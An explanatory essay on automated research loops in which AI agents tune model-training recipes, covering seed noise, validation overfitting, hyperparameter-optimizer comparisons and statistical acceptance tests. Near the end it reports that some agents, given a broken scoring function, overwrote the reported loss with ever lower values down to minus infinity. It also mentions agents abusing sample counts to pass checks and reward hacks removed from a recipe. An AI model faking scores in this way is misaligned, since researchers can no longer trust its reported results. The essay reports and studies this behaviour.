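Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, however many steps the hardware completes. The program then measures the validation loss in bits per byte, and the edit stays only if the loss has improved. One GPU can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

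VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one overnight session lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then let an agent work for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his program for training small chat models. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 worth keeping.

When Karpathy applied those changes together to a 24-layer model, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the changes came from a private version of autoresearch, so the public program might not find the same ones.

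A model counts as matching GPT-2 if it scores above 0.2565 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 evaluations. Karpathy had run the older recipe seven times, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven runs fell below the threshold, and the average, 0.2571, was barely above it. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690, even though they used about 8% less training text for a model of the same size. If the new recipe's scores vary as much as the old one's, the improvement in the average is nearly four times its standard error.

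This is good evidence that the 20 changes helped as a group, but not that each one helped, because Karpathy compared runs with all of the changes to runs with none of them.

### Changes that did not reproduce

An early session kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. The list in *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab*, from Garry's List, includes "add 5% warmup", a learning-rate warm-up over the first 5% of the run. According to notes on a later session, posted in Karpathy's name, the benefit of this warm-up did not reproduce. A favored random seed, 137, didn't help the second time either. The blogger adlrocha quotes the comment that followed, "These things are fragile," in *Auto-research*.

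The warm-up may have looked useful in the earlier session by chance, or it may help only with that session's recipe. The later session began with several other changes, including a smaller batch and a deeper model. Running the earlier recipe several times with the warm-up and several times without it would distinguish between these explanations.

The seed is a simpler case, because starting weights that happen to work well with one recipe are not especially likely to work well with another. An agent that switches seeds and keeps the better score has not improved the recipe.

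A lucky baseline run can make real improvements harder to find. Suppose a training recipe's score, where lower is better, averages 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a lucky seed gives 0.978. The agent then finds a change that lowers the average to 0.979. If the change also removes the seed's advantage, a single run will beat 0.978 only about 16% of the time, so the loop will probably reject the improvement.

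The same problem appeared when many people pooled their results. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes an agent that ran 100 experiments in which only the seed changed. Many of the improvements other agents had claimed were no larger than the variation between seeds.

Some of the changes that agents keep can do harm. The company Prime Intellect let agents compete to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, then removed components from the resulting recipes one at a time. In the most thorough round, this saved about 20 more steps because some components had been slowing training. The agent also retuned some settings in that round, which may account for part of the saving.

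Removing changes one at a time takes little compute compared with the search that found them. Testing 20 changes with five runs without each one, plus five runs of the full recipe, takes 105 runs, or less than nine hours at five minutes per run. Prime Intellect used about 5% of its runs for this.

### A learning rate that changed before each run

An experiment tests a proposal only if the computer runs the code the agent proposed. A developer writing for O'Reilly describes an overnight autoresearch session in which a linter, a program that checks and tidies code, altered the agent's code before it ran. Each time the agent saved the training file on the rented machine, the linter changed one of the learning rates, SCALAR_LR, from 0.5 to 0.3.

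The agent checked its edits in Git, which stores successive versions of the code. The linter altered the file after this check, just before the run, so the agent saw nothing wrong. The run didn't crash, and its scores were plausible.

Of the session's 40 experiments, the agent kept 9 and discarded 28, and 3 crashed. Validation loss fell 5.9% overall, but experiments 30 to 38 brought no improvement. The developer read the logs to find out why and discovered the altered setting.

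The developer estimates the loss at roughly four hours of computing. Forty five-minute runs take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the estimate is hard to explain unless there were long waits between runs. The article reports no rerun with the intended value. The scores may have stopped improving because of the linter, or because the agent had used up the easy improvements.

Even if 0.3 was a good learning rate, the altered file made the records unreliable, because an experiment recorded with a rate of 0.5 had used 0.3. If the linter started changing the file partway through the session, the loop was also comparing new candidates with an incumbent trained at a different rate, and a good change could lose for that reason alone.

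The developer plans to add a file check, about three lines of code, before every experiment. The program could compute a checksum, a short value derived from a file's contents, when the agent commits its edit and again when training starts. It would stop the run if the two differed.

METR (2026) describes a related fault that a checksum would miss in its analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The file contained the intended value for a setting called window_size, but the compiled program ignored it. People overlooked this for months until an AI system named Station found it. To catch such a fault, someone has to change the setting and check whether the program behaves differently.

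### Hundreds of experiments on one validation set

Every autoresearch experiment uses the same validation text, and the loop keeps changes that merely happen to suit it. Soon after the release, a user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the text.

If 700 changes have no general effect, but each shifts the loss on the evaluation text by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the best of them will appear to lower the loss by about 0.0016. A loop that stacks several such changes can build up a larger false gain. Rerunning the winner with new seeds won't expose the false gain, because the model would still be tested on the passages it happens to suit, but testing it on a separate text would.

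Karpathy acknowledged the risk, according to adlrocha. The main evidence that his gains were real is that changes the agent found on a 12-layer model improved a 24-layer model on CORE. CORE is a set of 22 evaluations that differ from the loss autoresearch minimizes. Changes that only suited a few passages of validation text would be unlikely to improve a larger model's CORE score.

The larger model's validation loss also improved, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is tiny and the search may have used the same validation text.

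Success with one larger model doesn't mean that everything found in five-minute runs will carry over. The biggest single gain in the early sessions came from halving the batch from about 524,000 to 262,000 tokens, which lets the model take more steps in five minutes. But in Karpathy's own tests with larger models, recorded in the notes on nanochat, a 26-layer model trained best with a batch of about a million tokens, twice the size that suited 12 layers. A short time limit favors whatever learns fastest at the start, which may not work best in a long run.

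### Tuning under another name

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good models and settings, which companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that earlier methods for designing architectures automatically were far weaker because they had no language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*).

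Most of the changes listed for the early session gave existing settings new values, such as a higher learning rate for one part of the model. Karpathy later reported a second round that cut training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. In that round the agent also added new code, including an extra connection between layers, after he told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Simple changes can still matter a great deal. METR classified all 77 records in the speedrun up to March 2026 and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. But *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that mostly adjusts numbers offers little beyond the classical tools. The natural test is to give those tools the same task.

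### How TPE and CMA-ES choose the next run

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests nine methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time, in five-minute runs, and every search was repeated with three seeds. All searches started from Karpathy's default recipe, which has a loss of about 0.991.

A script collected 14 settings from the training file, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. Eight of the methods could change only these settings. The ninth, modeled on autoresearch, had a language model rewrite the whole file.

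The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) sorts past runs into a good group and the rest, then favors values that are more common in the good group. Suppose 60% of the good runs and 20% of the others used a learning rate near 0.04, a ratio of 3. For rates near 0.1, the shares are 10% and 25%, a ratio of 0.4. TPE will then favor rates near 0.04. Basic TPE treats each setting separately, so it can miss values that work well only in combination.

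CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) handles combinations of settings better. It draws candidates at random from a cloud around a central recipe, then moves the center toward the candidates that scored best. A step size controls the cloud's width, and a table of numbers called the covariance matrix controls its shape. If the best candidates tend to have both more layers and a smaller batch, the cloud stretches in that direction, and later candidates with more layers will usually have smaller batches too.

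Both algorithms choose settings using only the values already tried and their scores, without any information about what a layer or a learning rate is. When a run exceeded the GPU's memory and crashed, the researchers assigned it a loss of 100, which steers both algorithms away from similar settings.

The other two classical methods were random search and SMAC, which predicts scores with many decision trees. The researchers also tested their own hybrid, Centaur, and two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts how candidates would score.

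| Method | Language model | Best loss (average ± standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
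| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing the code narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, even with Opus 4.6. But their results are too noisy to rank the agent with Opus against TPE, a classical method. The two differ by 0.0002, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.002. To detect a real difference of 0.0002 reliably, the researchers would have needed well over a thousand 24-hour searches with each method.

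Each score is also the lowest loss a search found in several hundred single runs, so it includes some luck. Retraining each winning recipe with new seeds would have removed much of this luck.

The comparison probably favors the classical methods in one way, because people had already chosen which ranges to search, a choice that an agent editing the file must make for itself. But it probably favors the agent in another, because the 24 hours covered only training, not the time the language models spent writing proposals. The agent was also simpler than a normal coding agent. It received the best file so far and the history, and returned a complete new file, with no tools and no way to look anything up.

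### An agent that stayed near the default

The agent limited to 14 settings did worst. Its average of 0.9904 was barely better than the default recipe's 0.991. TPE reached 0.9768 with the same 14 settings, so the limit to those settings does not explain the agent's poor result.

The agent barely explored. With each setting scaled from 0 to 1, its consecutive proposals were 0.057 apart on average, about a tenth of the distance for CMA-ES. It seems to have treated the default as nearly right and made small adjustments around it. The same model did better when it could edit the code, averaging 0.9814.

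This agent ran on the open model Qwen3.5-27B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The researchers did not test Opus 4.6 under the same restriction, so the difference between 0.9904 and the 0.9770 that Opus achieved by editing code may come from the model, the restriction, or both. Chan and Mora Jimenez found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat random search in every comparison, which suggests that a stronger model can do well with a fixed list of settings.

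Editing code demands more of the model. With a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the code-editing agent ended at 0.9910, no better than the default. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to produce working code in 87% to 94% of its attempts.

### What the memory failures show

The two versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of runs, about as often as random search (56%). Both versions could see the full history, so Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that small and mid-sized language models fail to keep track of earlier failures.

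The original design's failure rate is the better evidence for this, because that design shows failed runs to the model. Even so, 48% of its runs failed, compared with only 11% for TPE, which received the same kind of information. The researchers' comparison of the two versions lists failed runs as hidden from the part of the Optuna version that predicts scores. If so, that version's model had little chance to learn from the crashes.

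The failures took little time, because a run that exceeds the memory limit crashes within 30 seconds. Random search had about 318 crashes per search, which took up at most 2.7 of the 24 hours. It still completed about 250 full runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. The roughly 30 extra runs can hardly explain why TPE's best loss was 0.0105 lower. A high failure rate is more likely a sign that a search isn't using its earlier results.

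A low failure rate does not guarantee a good score. Ferreira and colleagues write that avoiding memory failures mattered more than exploring widely, but the agent that stayed near the default had the fewest failures (1%) and the worst score. SMAC came close to TPE despite running out of memory in 36% of its runs.

### Centaur

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every run. In about 30% of runs, Centaur also gives the language model the proposal, the five best recipes, the last 20 results, and the center, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES's sampling distribution. The model may replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES learns from the outcome in either case.

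The language model nearly always used its right to intervene. Qwen3.5-27B replaced every proposal it saw, and the 0.8-billion model replaced 95% of them.

In one reported run, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 examples, a total batch of 133,143 tokens, a learning rate (SCALAR_LR) of 0.208, and long-range attention in every layer, which lets each word draw on all of the preceding text. The language model changed the batch to 64 and the total to 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched every layer to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and raised the learning rate to 0.3. The result was the best configuration so far, with a loss of 0.9837.

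CMA-ES has no access to facts like these. But nobody trained the model with the original proposal, so the run doesn't show that the replacement was better. The learning rate is the same one the linter had imposed in the developer's session. Ferreira and colleagues note that 0.3 is closer to where good recipes cluster, which is another reason to doubt that the linter caused that session to stall.

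In the search examined in detail, the language model chose 88 of the 275 candidates (32%) and 6 of the 24 that set a new record (25%). Its candidates were therefore slightly less likely to set a record than those from CMA-ES. They could still have helped indirectly by shifting CMA-ES's sampling distribution toward better recipes.

Centaur reached the study's best average, 0.9739, with Opus 4.6. Its lead over TPE is roughly two standard errors, which is promising but not conclusive with only three searches per method. The evidence for the smaller models is weaker. The paper states that a 0.8-billion-parameter model is enough to outperform every classical method, but Centaur averaged 0.9766 with that model, only 0.0002 better than TPE.

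Changing how often the language model intervened had a clearer effect.

| Share of runs given to the language model | Centaur, 0.8 billion parameters | Centaur, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

Most of these averages come from only two searches, so the small differences in the first four rows mean little. The drop at 80% is much larger. With Qwen3.5-27B in charge of most runs, the hybrid did about as badly as the agent that worked alone with the 14 settings.

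Ferreira and colleagues attribute Opus's lead to better suggestions, but the table shows that the smallest model came within 0.0005 of Opus when intervening in only 10% of runs. Perhaps CMA-ES benefits from any occasional change to its proposals. The researchers could test this with a version that replaces 10% or 30% of the proposals at random, or one that only rounds batch sizes to powers of two. If these did as well, the language model's knowledge would not be the cause.

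Centaur searches only the 14 settings. The researchers suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, so that the agent could add new settings and CMA-ES could choose their values. Each would then do what it did best in the study, but the researchers have not tried this pairing.

### Later models

Opus 4.6 is an old model by the standards of December 2026. In May 2026, Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, ran a similar loop ten times with each of three OpenAI models and compared them with a program that picked a random value for a setting at every step. GPT-5.5 beat the random program, and so did GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast model that spends little time reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the random program.

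The fast model did about as well as GPT-5.5, partly because it ran more experiments in the roughly four hours available. Models that had more changes accepted did not necessarily reach a lower loss. GPT-5.3-Codex mostly adjusted learning rates, while the other two also changed the structure of the model being trained. Making that model deeper was the most effective change, but the fast model proposed it less often than other changes.

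Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a larger improvement. The company's system reached a loss of 0.9109 on the five-minute task, compared with an average of 0.9372 for the best recipe from autoresearch@home, a project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents work together. Before the comparison, Recursive removed some minor reward hacks (edits that improve the score without improving the model) from that recipe and retrained it with ten seeds.

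Recursive used a newer GPU than Ferreira and colleagues did, so more training fits into five minutes and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The changes that together produced its gains included ones to the architecture, the optimizer and the model's short-term memory. A tuner restricted to 14 settings could not have found most of these, however well it searched. When the system started from a plain, much weaker recipe, it still reached 0.9344. Recursive cautions that the underlying language models may already have known many of the techniques, including the community's.

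The results from Saponati and Recursive suggest that newer agents can beat random search and improve on recipes that many people have worked on. Neither ran TPE or CMA-ES alongside the agents, so it remains unclear whether such an agent would beat TPE at choosing values for a fixed list of settings. In a longer experiment by Prime Intellect, with models as recent as Claude Fable 5, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

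In one set of runs, Saponati also tested the agents with a scoring function that always returned the same number. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex usually worked out that it was broken and at first tried to repair it. They then overwrote the reported loss with lower and lower values, which the loop accepted as improvements. GPT-5.5 set it as low as minus infinity.

In another set, the function returned a fixed number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 40 runs, the lowest loss would be about 0.043 below the average, even though no change affected the score. That is more than the 0.028 Karpathy's agent gained overnight. None of the three models identified the score as pure noise. GPT-5.5 detected that the score was sensitive to chance, but responded by trying new random seeds and still treated a lower number as progress.

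## How eighteen models handled noisy training results

The scores in Saponati's last test were pure noise, so every change an agent kept was a false acceptance. Real training results often contain a real effect too, so an agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a change that helps. A team can discover a false acceptance by retraining the recipe, but a false rejection is harder to discover because few loops retest a change they have dropped.

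In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 attempts by 18 models at a task where both mistakes are easy to make.

### Fewer steps to the same loss

The task is a branch of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agent trains a GPT with 124 million parameters and tries to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. It may change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and related settings, but not the architecture or the data.

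The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600. Prime Intellect told the agents that a better method existed but gave them no internet access. Each agent worked without human help on a machine with eight GPUs, some for more than a week.

The table shows some of the results listed in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

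| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap to human record closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | not listed | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 25% | 399 | 2.7 |
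| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8% | 489 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 187 | 1.6 |

Prime Intellect reports that almost every model found the same winning ideas, and attributes the gaps in steps saved to how the models ran their experiments and interpreted the results. The number of experiments does not explain the gaps, since Muse Spark 1.1 ran 489 and saved 58 steps, while Opus 5 ran 292 and saved 370.

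### The eight-run check

To claim a result, an agent starts a script that trains its recipe eight times, on seeds the agent can't change. A second program, which the agent can't edit, accepts the claim only if the eight losses average less than 3.27859. The claim is that the recipe reaches a loss of 3.28, so the extra 0.00141 is a margin against luck. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand.

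These figures reveal how much seed noise the organizers assumed. If the losses follow a bell curve, an average falls 3.09 or more standard errors below its true value once in a thousand times. The margin of 0.00141 must therefore equal about 3.09 standard errors. The standard error of an eight-run average is the seed noise σ divided by √8, so

σ = √8 × 0.00141 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a similar figure from a separate measurement. A student team trained the unchanged recipe from the contest's main branch ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.00145. With that much noise, the chance of passing by luck would be about three in a thousand.

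A one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck adds up over many attempts. Suppose an agent submits 100 recipes that bring no real gain, each with a true average of exactly 3.28. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. This is close to the worst case, because a recipe with a true average of 3.281 would pass only if its measured average fell more than five standard errors below the true one.

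The fixed seeds also keep an agent from getting a lucky score by resubmitting the same recipe, since the eight losses would barely change. But an agent that searches for long enough could settle on a recipe that happens to suit those eight seeds. Retraining the winning recipes on new seeds would show whether it had.

The rule is stricter than the one in Prime Intellect's first experiment, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). In that experiment, one agent based its claim on 31 training runs and another on eight. The company says it fixed the procedure because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

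The company doesn't describe the abuse, but an agent that chooses its own number of runs can check the average after each one and stop when it is favorable. Checking after every run from the 8th to the 31st would raise the chance of a lucky pass from one in a thousand to about five in a thousand.

### Good ideas rejected on weak evidence

The eight-run check protects the records from false acceptances, but it can't bring back an idea that the agent has already dropped. Giving every idea eight runs would take too long. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (2026), a talk about the project by its lead researcher, Bakouch. An agent that ran only these checks, one run at a time, could complete 9 to 12 a day.

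A single run is enough to expose a bad failure. The student team first gave each idea one run, and about a third failed. One of these raised the loss by 0.04, nearly 30 times the seed noise. The team usually tested the remaining ideas with eight runs, as djdumpling describes.

Small gains are much harder to detect. Suppose a change lowers the average loss by 0.001. In the student team's measurements, cutting 30 of 1,440 steps raised the loss by 0.00375, so a gain of 0.001 would be equivalent to about eight steps. The loss of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.0013, so if an agent runs the old and new recipes once each, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0018. The better recipe will then look worse 29% of the time. With three runs of each recipe, this falls to 17%, and with eight, to 6%.

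Weaker models often stopped after the first run. Prime Intellect found that these models gave up whole families of ideas because of a result from one seed. They also threw away small gains that could not pass the check by themselves.

When gains add up, that second habit can lead an agent to reject changes that would probably pass together. Suppose a recipe's true average is exactly 3.28, and three available changes each lower it by 0.0007. The recipe passes the check about 6% of the time with one change, 49% with two, and 93% with all three. An agent that tests each change separately and requires each one to pass will reject all three about 83% of the time.

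Running more seeds doesn't help if the code is wrong. Scaling bugs in Grok 4.5's own code twice erased the benefit of row normalization, which rescales the rows of a weight matrix's update. Weaker models treated such failures as proof that the idea was bad.

Kimi K3 handled a similar failure better. It tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.31 for its usual type. It then ran SOAP on a small artificial problem with a known solution, where SOAP's steps pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. One of SOAP's running averages no longer matched the coordinates it was using. Correcting this lowered the training loss to 3.571, which was still far too high, and Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

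Even this rejection may have been premature. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, agents also gave up on SOAP early. The company doubts this was justified, because the agents did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new optimizer. In the last session of that experiment, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for some of the model's weights.

An agent can also reject an idea by stopping its run too soon. In the first experiment, OpenAI's Codex sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling. According to djdumpling, the last 200 steps on the contest's main branch almost entirely determine whether a recipe reaches 3.28. A recipe that is behind before then may still finish ahead.

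### Old results and new recipes

A failed test shows only that a change did not help the recipe it was tried on. Fang and colleagues made a similar point about LLMZero, whose settings depend on each other. The stronger models in the speedrun revisited old results when the recipe changed.

Opus 5 retuned β2, which controls how far back the optimizer averages the size of earlier gradients, and the new value produced a record. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had earned it the previous record, because a new normalization step had made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

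After each addition, the stronger models also removed components one at a time and dropped those that had stopped helping. Agents in the first experiment rarely did this on their own.

Returning to rejected ideas also gives useless ones another chance to look good by luck. The stronger models reduced this risk by testing borderline results on three seeds. They ran all eight seeds only when their estimate of the noise suggested it was worthwhile.

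The models' evidence was still sometimes weak. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients for one step of the optimizer, and they looked much better than the standard ones in a numerical test. In training, they gave a higher loss (3.28895, compared with 3.28684). Prime Intellect presents this as experiment correcting theory, but if these were single runs on different seeds, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result would be much more convincing if the runs shared a seed.

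### Variation on the same seed

The agents' instructions contained an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too large. An agent that relied on this estimate would dismiss some real gains as chance. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself.

In 42 attempts, the agent found that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even with the same seed, a fact Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the instructions. GPUs perform many calculations at once and may add up the results in a different order each time. This changes the rounding errors, which can grow during training.

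Same-seed variation is much smaller than seed noise, which makes a cheaper comparison possible. If two recipes run on the same seed, a lucky seed can help both, and much of the luck cancels out when the agent subtracts one loss from the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two recipes' losses across seeds. With one run of each recipe, the difference then has a standard deviation of

0.0013 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

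When two recipes are trained with the same seed, the standard error of the difference between their results depends on ρ, the correlation between those results. If ρ is 0, the standard error is 0.0018, the same as with separate seeds. If ρ is 0.9, it is about 0.0006, and reaching that precision with separate seeds would take ten runs of each recipe. Several models redesigned their screening to use shared seeds.

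How much this saves depends on whether a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other. Small variation between runs with the same seed shows only that an identical recipe repeats its result closely. A recipe with a slightly different learning rate will probably react to a seed similarly, but one with a new optimizer may not. Karpathy's favored seed did not help the second time, which suggests that luck does not always carry over. An agent could estimate ρ from the eight losses that the script records for each submitted recipe.

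Attempts in which agents measured the noise tended to rank near the top, but measuring it may not be why they succeeded. A more capable model may be better at both statistics and choosing experiments. The organizers also extended attempts that were already doing well, which gave those agents more time to measure the noise. A better test would give one model the correct noise figure and a method for shared-seed comparisons in half of its attempts, then compare the two halves after equal time.

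The evidence on the other habits is also limited, because Prime Intellect gives examples from the agents' records but does not count how often each model gave up after one seed or returned to an old idea.

### Variation between attempts

The agents' searches also vary from one attempt to the next. Prime Intellect started at least three attempts for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two attempts by the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart. The gap was still 43 steps after each had run 100 experiments, and 40 steps after each had written the same amount of output.

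The 24-hour results of Fable 5 and Opus 5 differ by only 35 steps, too few to show which model was better at that stage. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger, but it worked three times as long. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was 230 steps ahead of Kimi K2.7, more than four times the gap between the two attempts by one model.

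Judging each model by its best attempt makes every model look better than its average, especially those with many attempts. If 54 steps is a typical gap between two attempts, their standard deviation is about 48 steps. The best of three attempts would then beat the model's average by about 40 steps, and the best of eight by about 68. These figures are rough because they rest on a single pair of attempts.

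Results also depend on the experiment's conditions. Codex with GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in the first experiment, when it could read other contestants' entries, but only to 3,234 in the second, when it had no internet access. It also worked for much less time in the second, so losing access to other people's ideas may explain only part of the difference.

Prime Intellect says the benchmark's variance is large and attributes it to both seed noise and the randomness of the agents. During the experiment, the organizers also adjusted the software that restarted agents, and several attempts were still running when they published the table. They still conclude that the results separate the models into tiers. In his July talk, Bakouch had said that the first experiment lacked structure and that a real benchmark would need multiple seeds. The second experiment used multiple seeds for the first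 day, but later results generally come from one selected attempt for each combination of model and software.

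## Statistical tests for accepting a change

Prime Intellect let its agents decide which gains to pursue and applied its fixed eight-run check only to the results they claimed. A loop can instead apply a fixed rule to every change to determine whether to keep it, whereas Du and colleagues applied their gates to a critic's comments. How many worthless changes get through depends on which scores the rule compares and how large a gain it requires.

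### One hundred worthless changes

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the loop trains each candidate once. Lower scores are better, and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the seed noise.

Under one common rule, the loop keeps a change if it beats the best score recorded so far, starting from a single run of the original recipe. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of doing so. The second must score best out of three runs, a chance of 1 in 3, and the hundredth must score best out of 101. The expected number of false acceptances is

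1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The final recorded score is the lowest of 101 runs. On average, the lowest of 101 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the log shows a gain of about that size even though nothing improved.

If the loop reruns the incumbent for every comparison, it compares two fresh runs of equally good recipes, so the candidate wins half the time and the loop keeps about 50 of the 100 changes. The recorded score is less misleading, however, because the score of the last accepted change is only the better of two runs, which overstates the recipe's expected score by 0.56σ on average.

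The first rule keeps fewer changes because even real improvements often fail to beat an incumbent's lucky recorded score. If that score is 2.5σ better than the incumbent's true performance, a change with a real gain of σ has only about a 7% chance of beating it in a single run.

A stricter rule is to rerun the incumbent and accept a change only if it gains at least two standard errors. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, so the candidate must beat the incumbent by at least 2.83σ. A worthless change passes 2.3% of the time. Out of 100 such changes, the loop keeps about two on average and still has a 90% chance of keeping at least one.

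Real training scores give similar results. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study with 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark modeled on the NanoGPT speedrun. The study estimated that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements, even if the check required a gain of at least 64 training steps.

### Real gains among the worthless changes

Useful changes tend to become rarer as a search goes on. In the public logs that *Rehearse* analyzes, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but 43% did from the sixth round on. Suppose that late in a search 10 of 100 changes are useful, and each of those brings a gain of σ.

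| Rule | Worthless changes kept (of 90) | Useful changes kept (of 10) | Kept changes that are worthless | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, one run of each recipe | 45 | 7.6 | 86% | 200 |
| Two standard errors, one run of each | 2.0 | 1.0 | 68% | 200 |
| Two standard errors, 16 runs of each | 2.0 | 8.0 | 20% | 3,200 |
| Any gain in one run of each, then two standard errors in 16 new runs of each | 1.0 | 6.1 | 14% | about 1,900 |

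With single runs, the stricter threshold rejects nearly all the worthless changes but also nine of the ten useful ones. About two-thirds of the changes it accepts are still worthless. Repeating the runs works much better but takes 16 times as much compute.

Screening candidates with one run first reduces that compute by about 40%. The second stage must use new runs, because the run that got a candidate through screening was probably lucky. A team could save more by reusing the incumbent's runs, but any luck in them would then affect every comparison.

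### Prompt edits that brought no gain

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) counts false acceptances in loops that edit prompts. One model suggests changes to the instructions of a small Qwen model that answers grade-school math problems. The keep-if-better rule compares scores on the same 40 questions in every round. *PACE* then audits the accepted edits on 120 questions that were not used in those decisions.

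In one setup, the model's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per search, and in the audit 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under this rule. The statistical gates accepted fewer than one edit per search and left accuracy within about a point of where it started.

A gate that rejected everything would have done just as well in this setup. The share of false edits is also uncertain, because a test of 120 questions can easily miss a real gain of one or two points.

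ZayxShawn therefore ran a second setup that had a known improvement. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The gates accepted only that edit. Keep-if-better accepted about three edits per search, and 30% to 42% of those acceptances were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it still reached the same final accuracy as the gates. Most of its false acceptances did little lasting damage in that case, but they would mislead anyone who used the log to learn which edits work.

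When a milder handicap left only 18 points to gain, keep-if-better gained all 18 and ZayxShawn's own gate gained 14.

### Checking the evidence repeatedly

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level lets a worthless change pass 5% of the time, provided that the team fixes the number of measurements in advance and checks the result once. To save computing, a loop may instead check after every batch and stop as soon as the result is significant. Each check gives a worthless change another chance to pass by luck, so it passes more than 5% of the time.

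*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates a loop that improves robot controllers. When the loop checked an ordinary statistical test after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200, it accepted 16.1% of worthless changes, about three times the intended rate.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error limit however often someone checks it. ZayxShawn's version works like a series of bets:

1. The model answers the same question with the old and the new instructions. The test ignores the question if both answers are right or both are wrong.
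2. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the new instructions each time.
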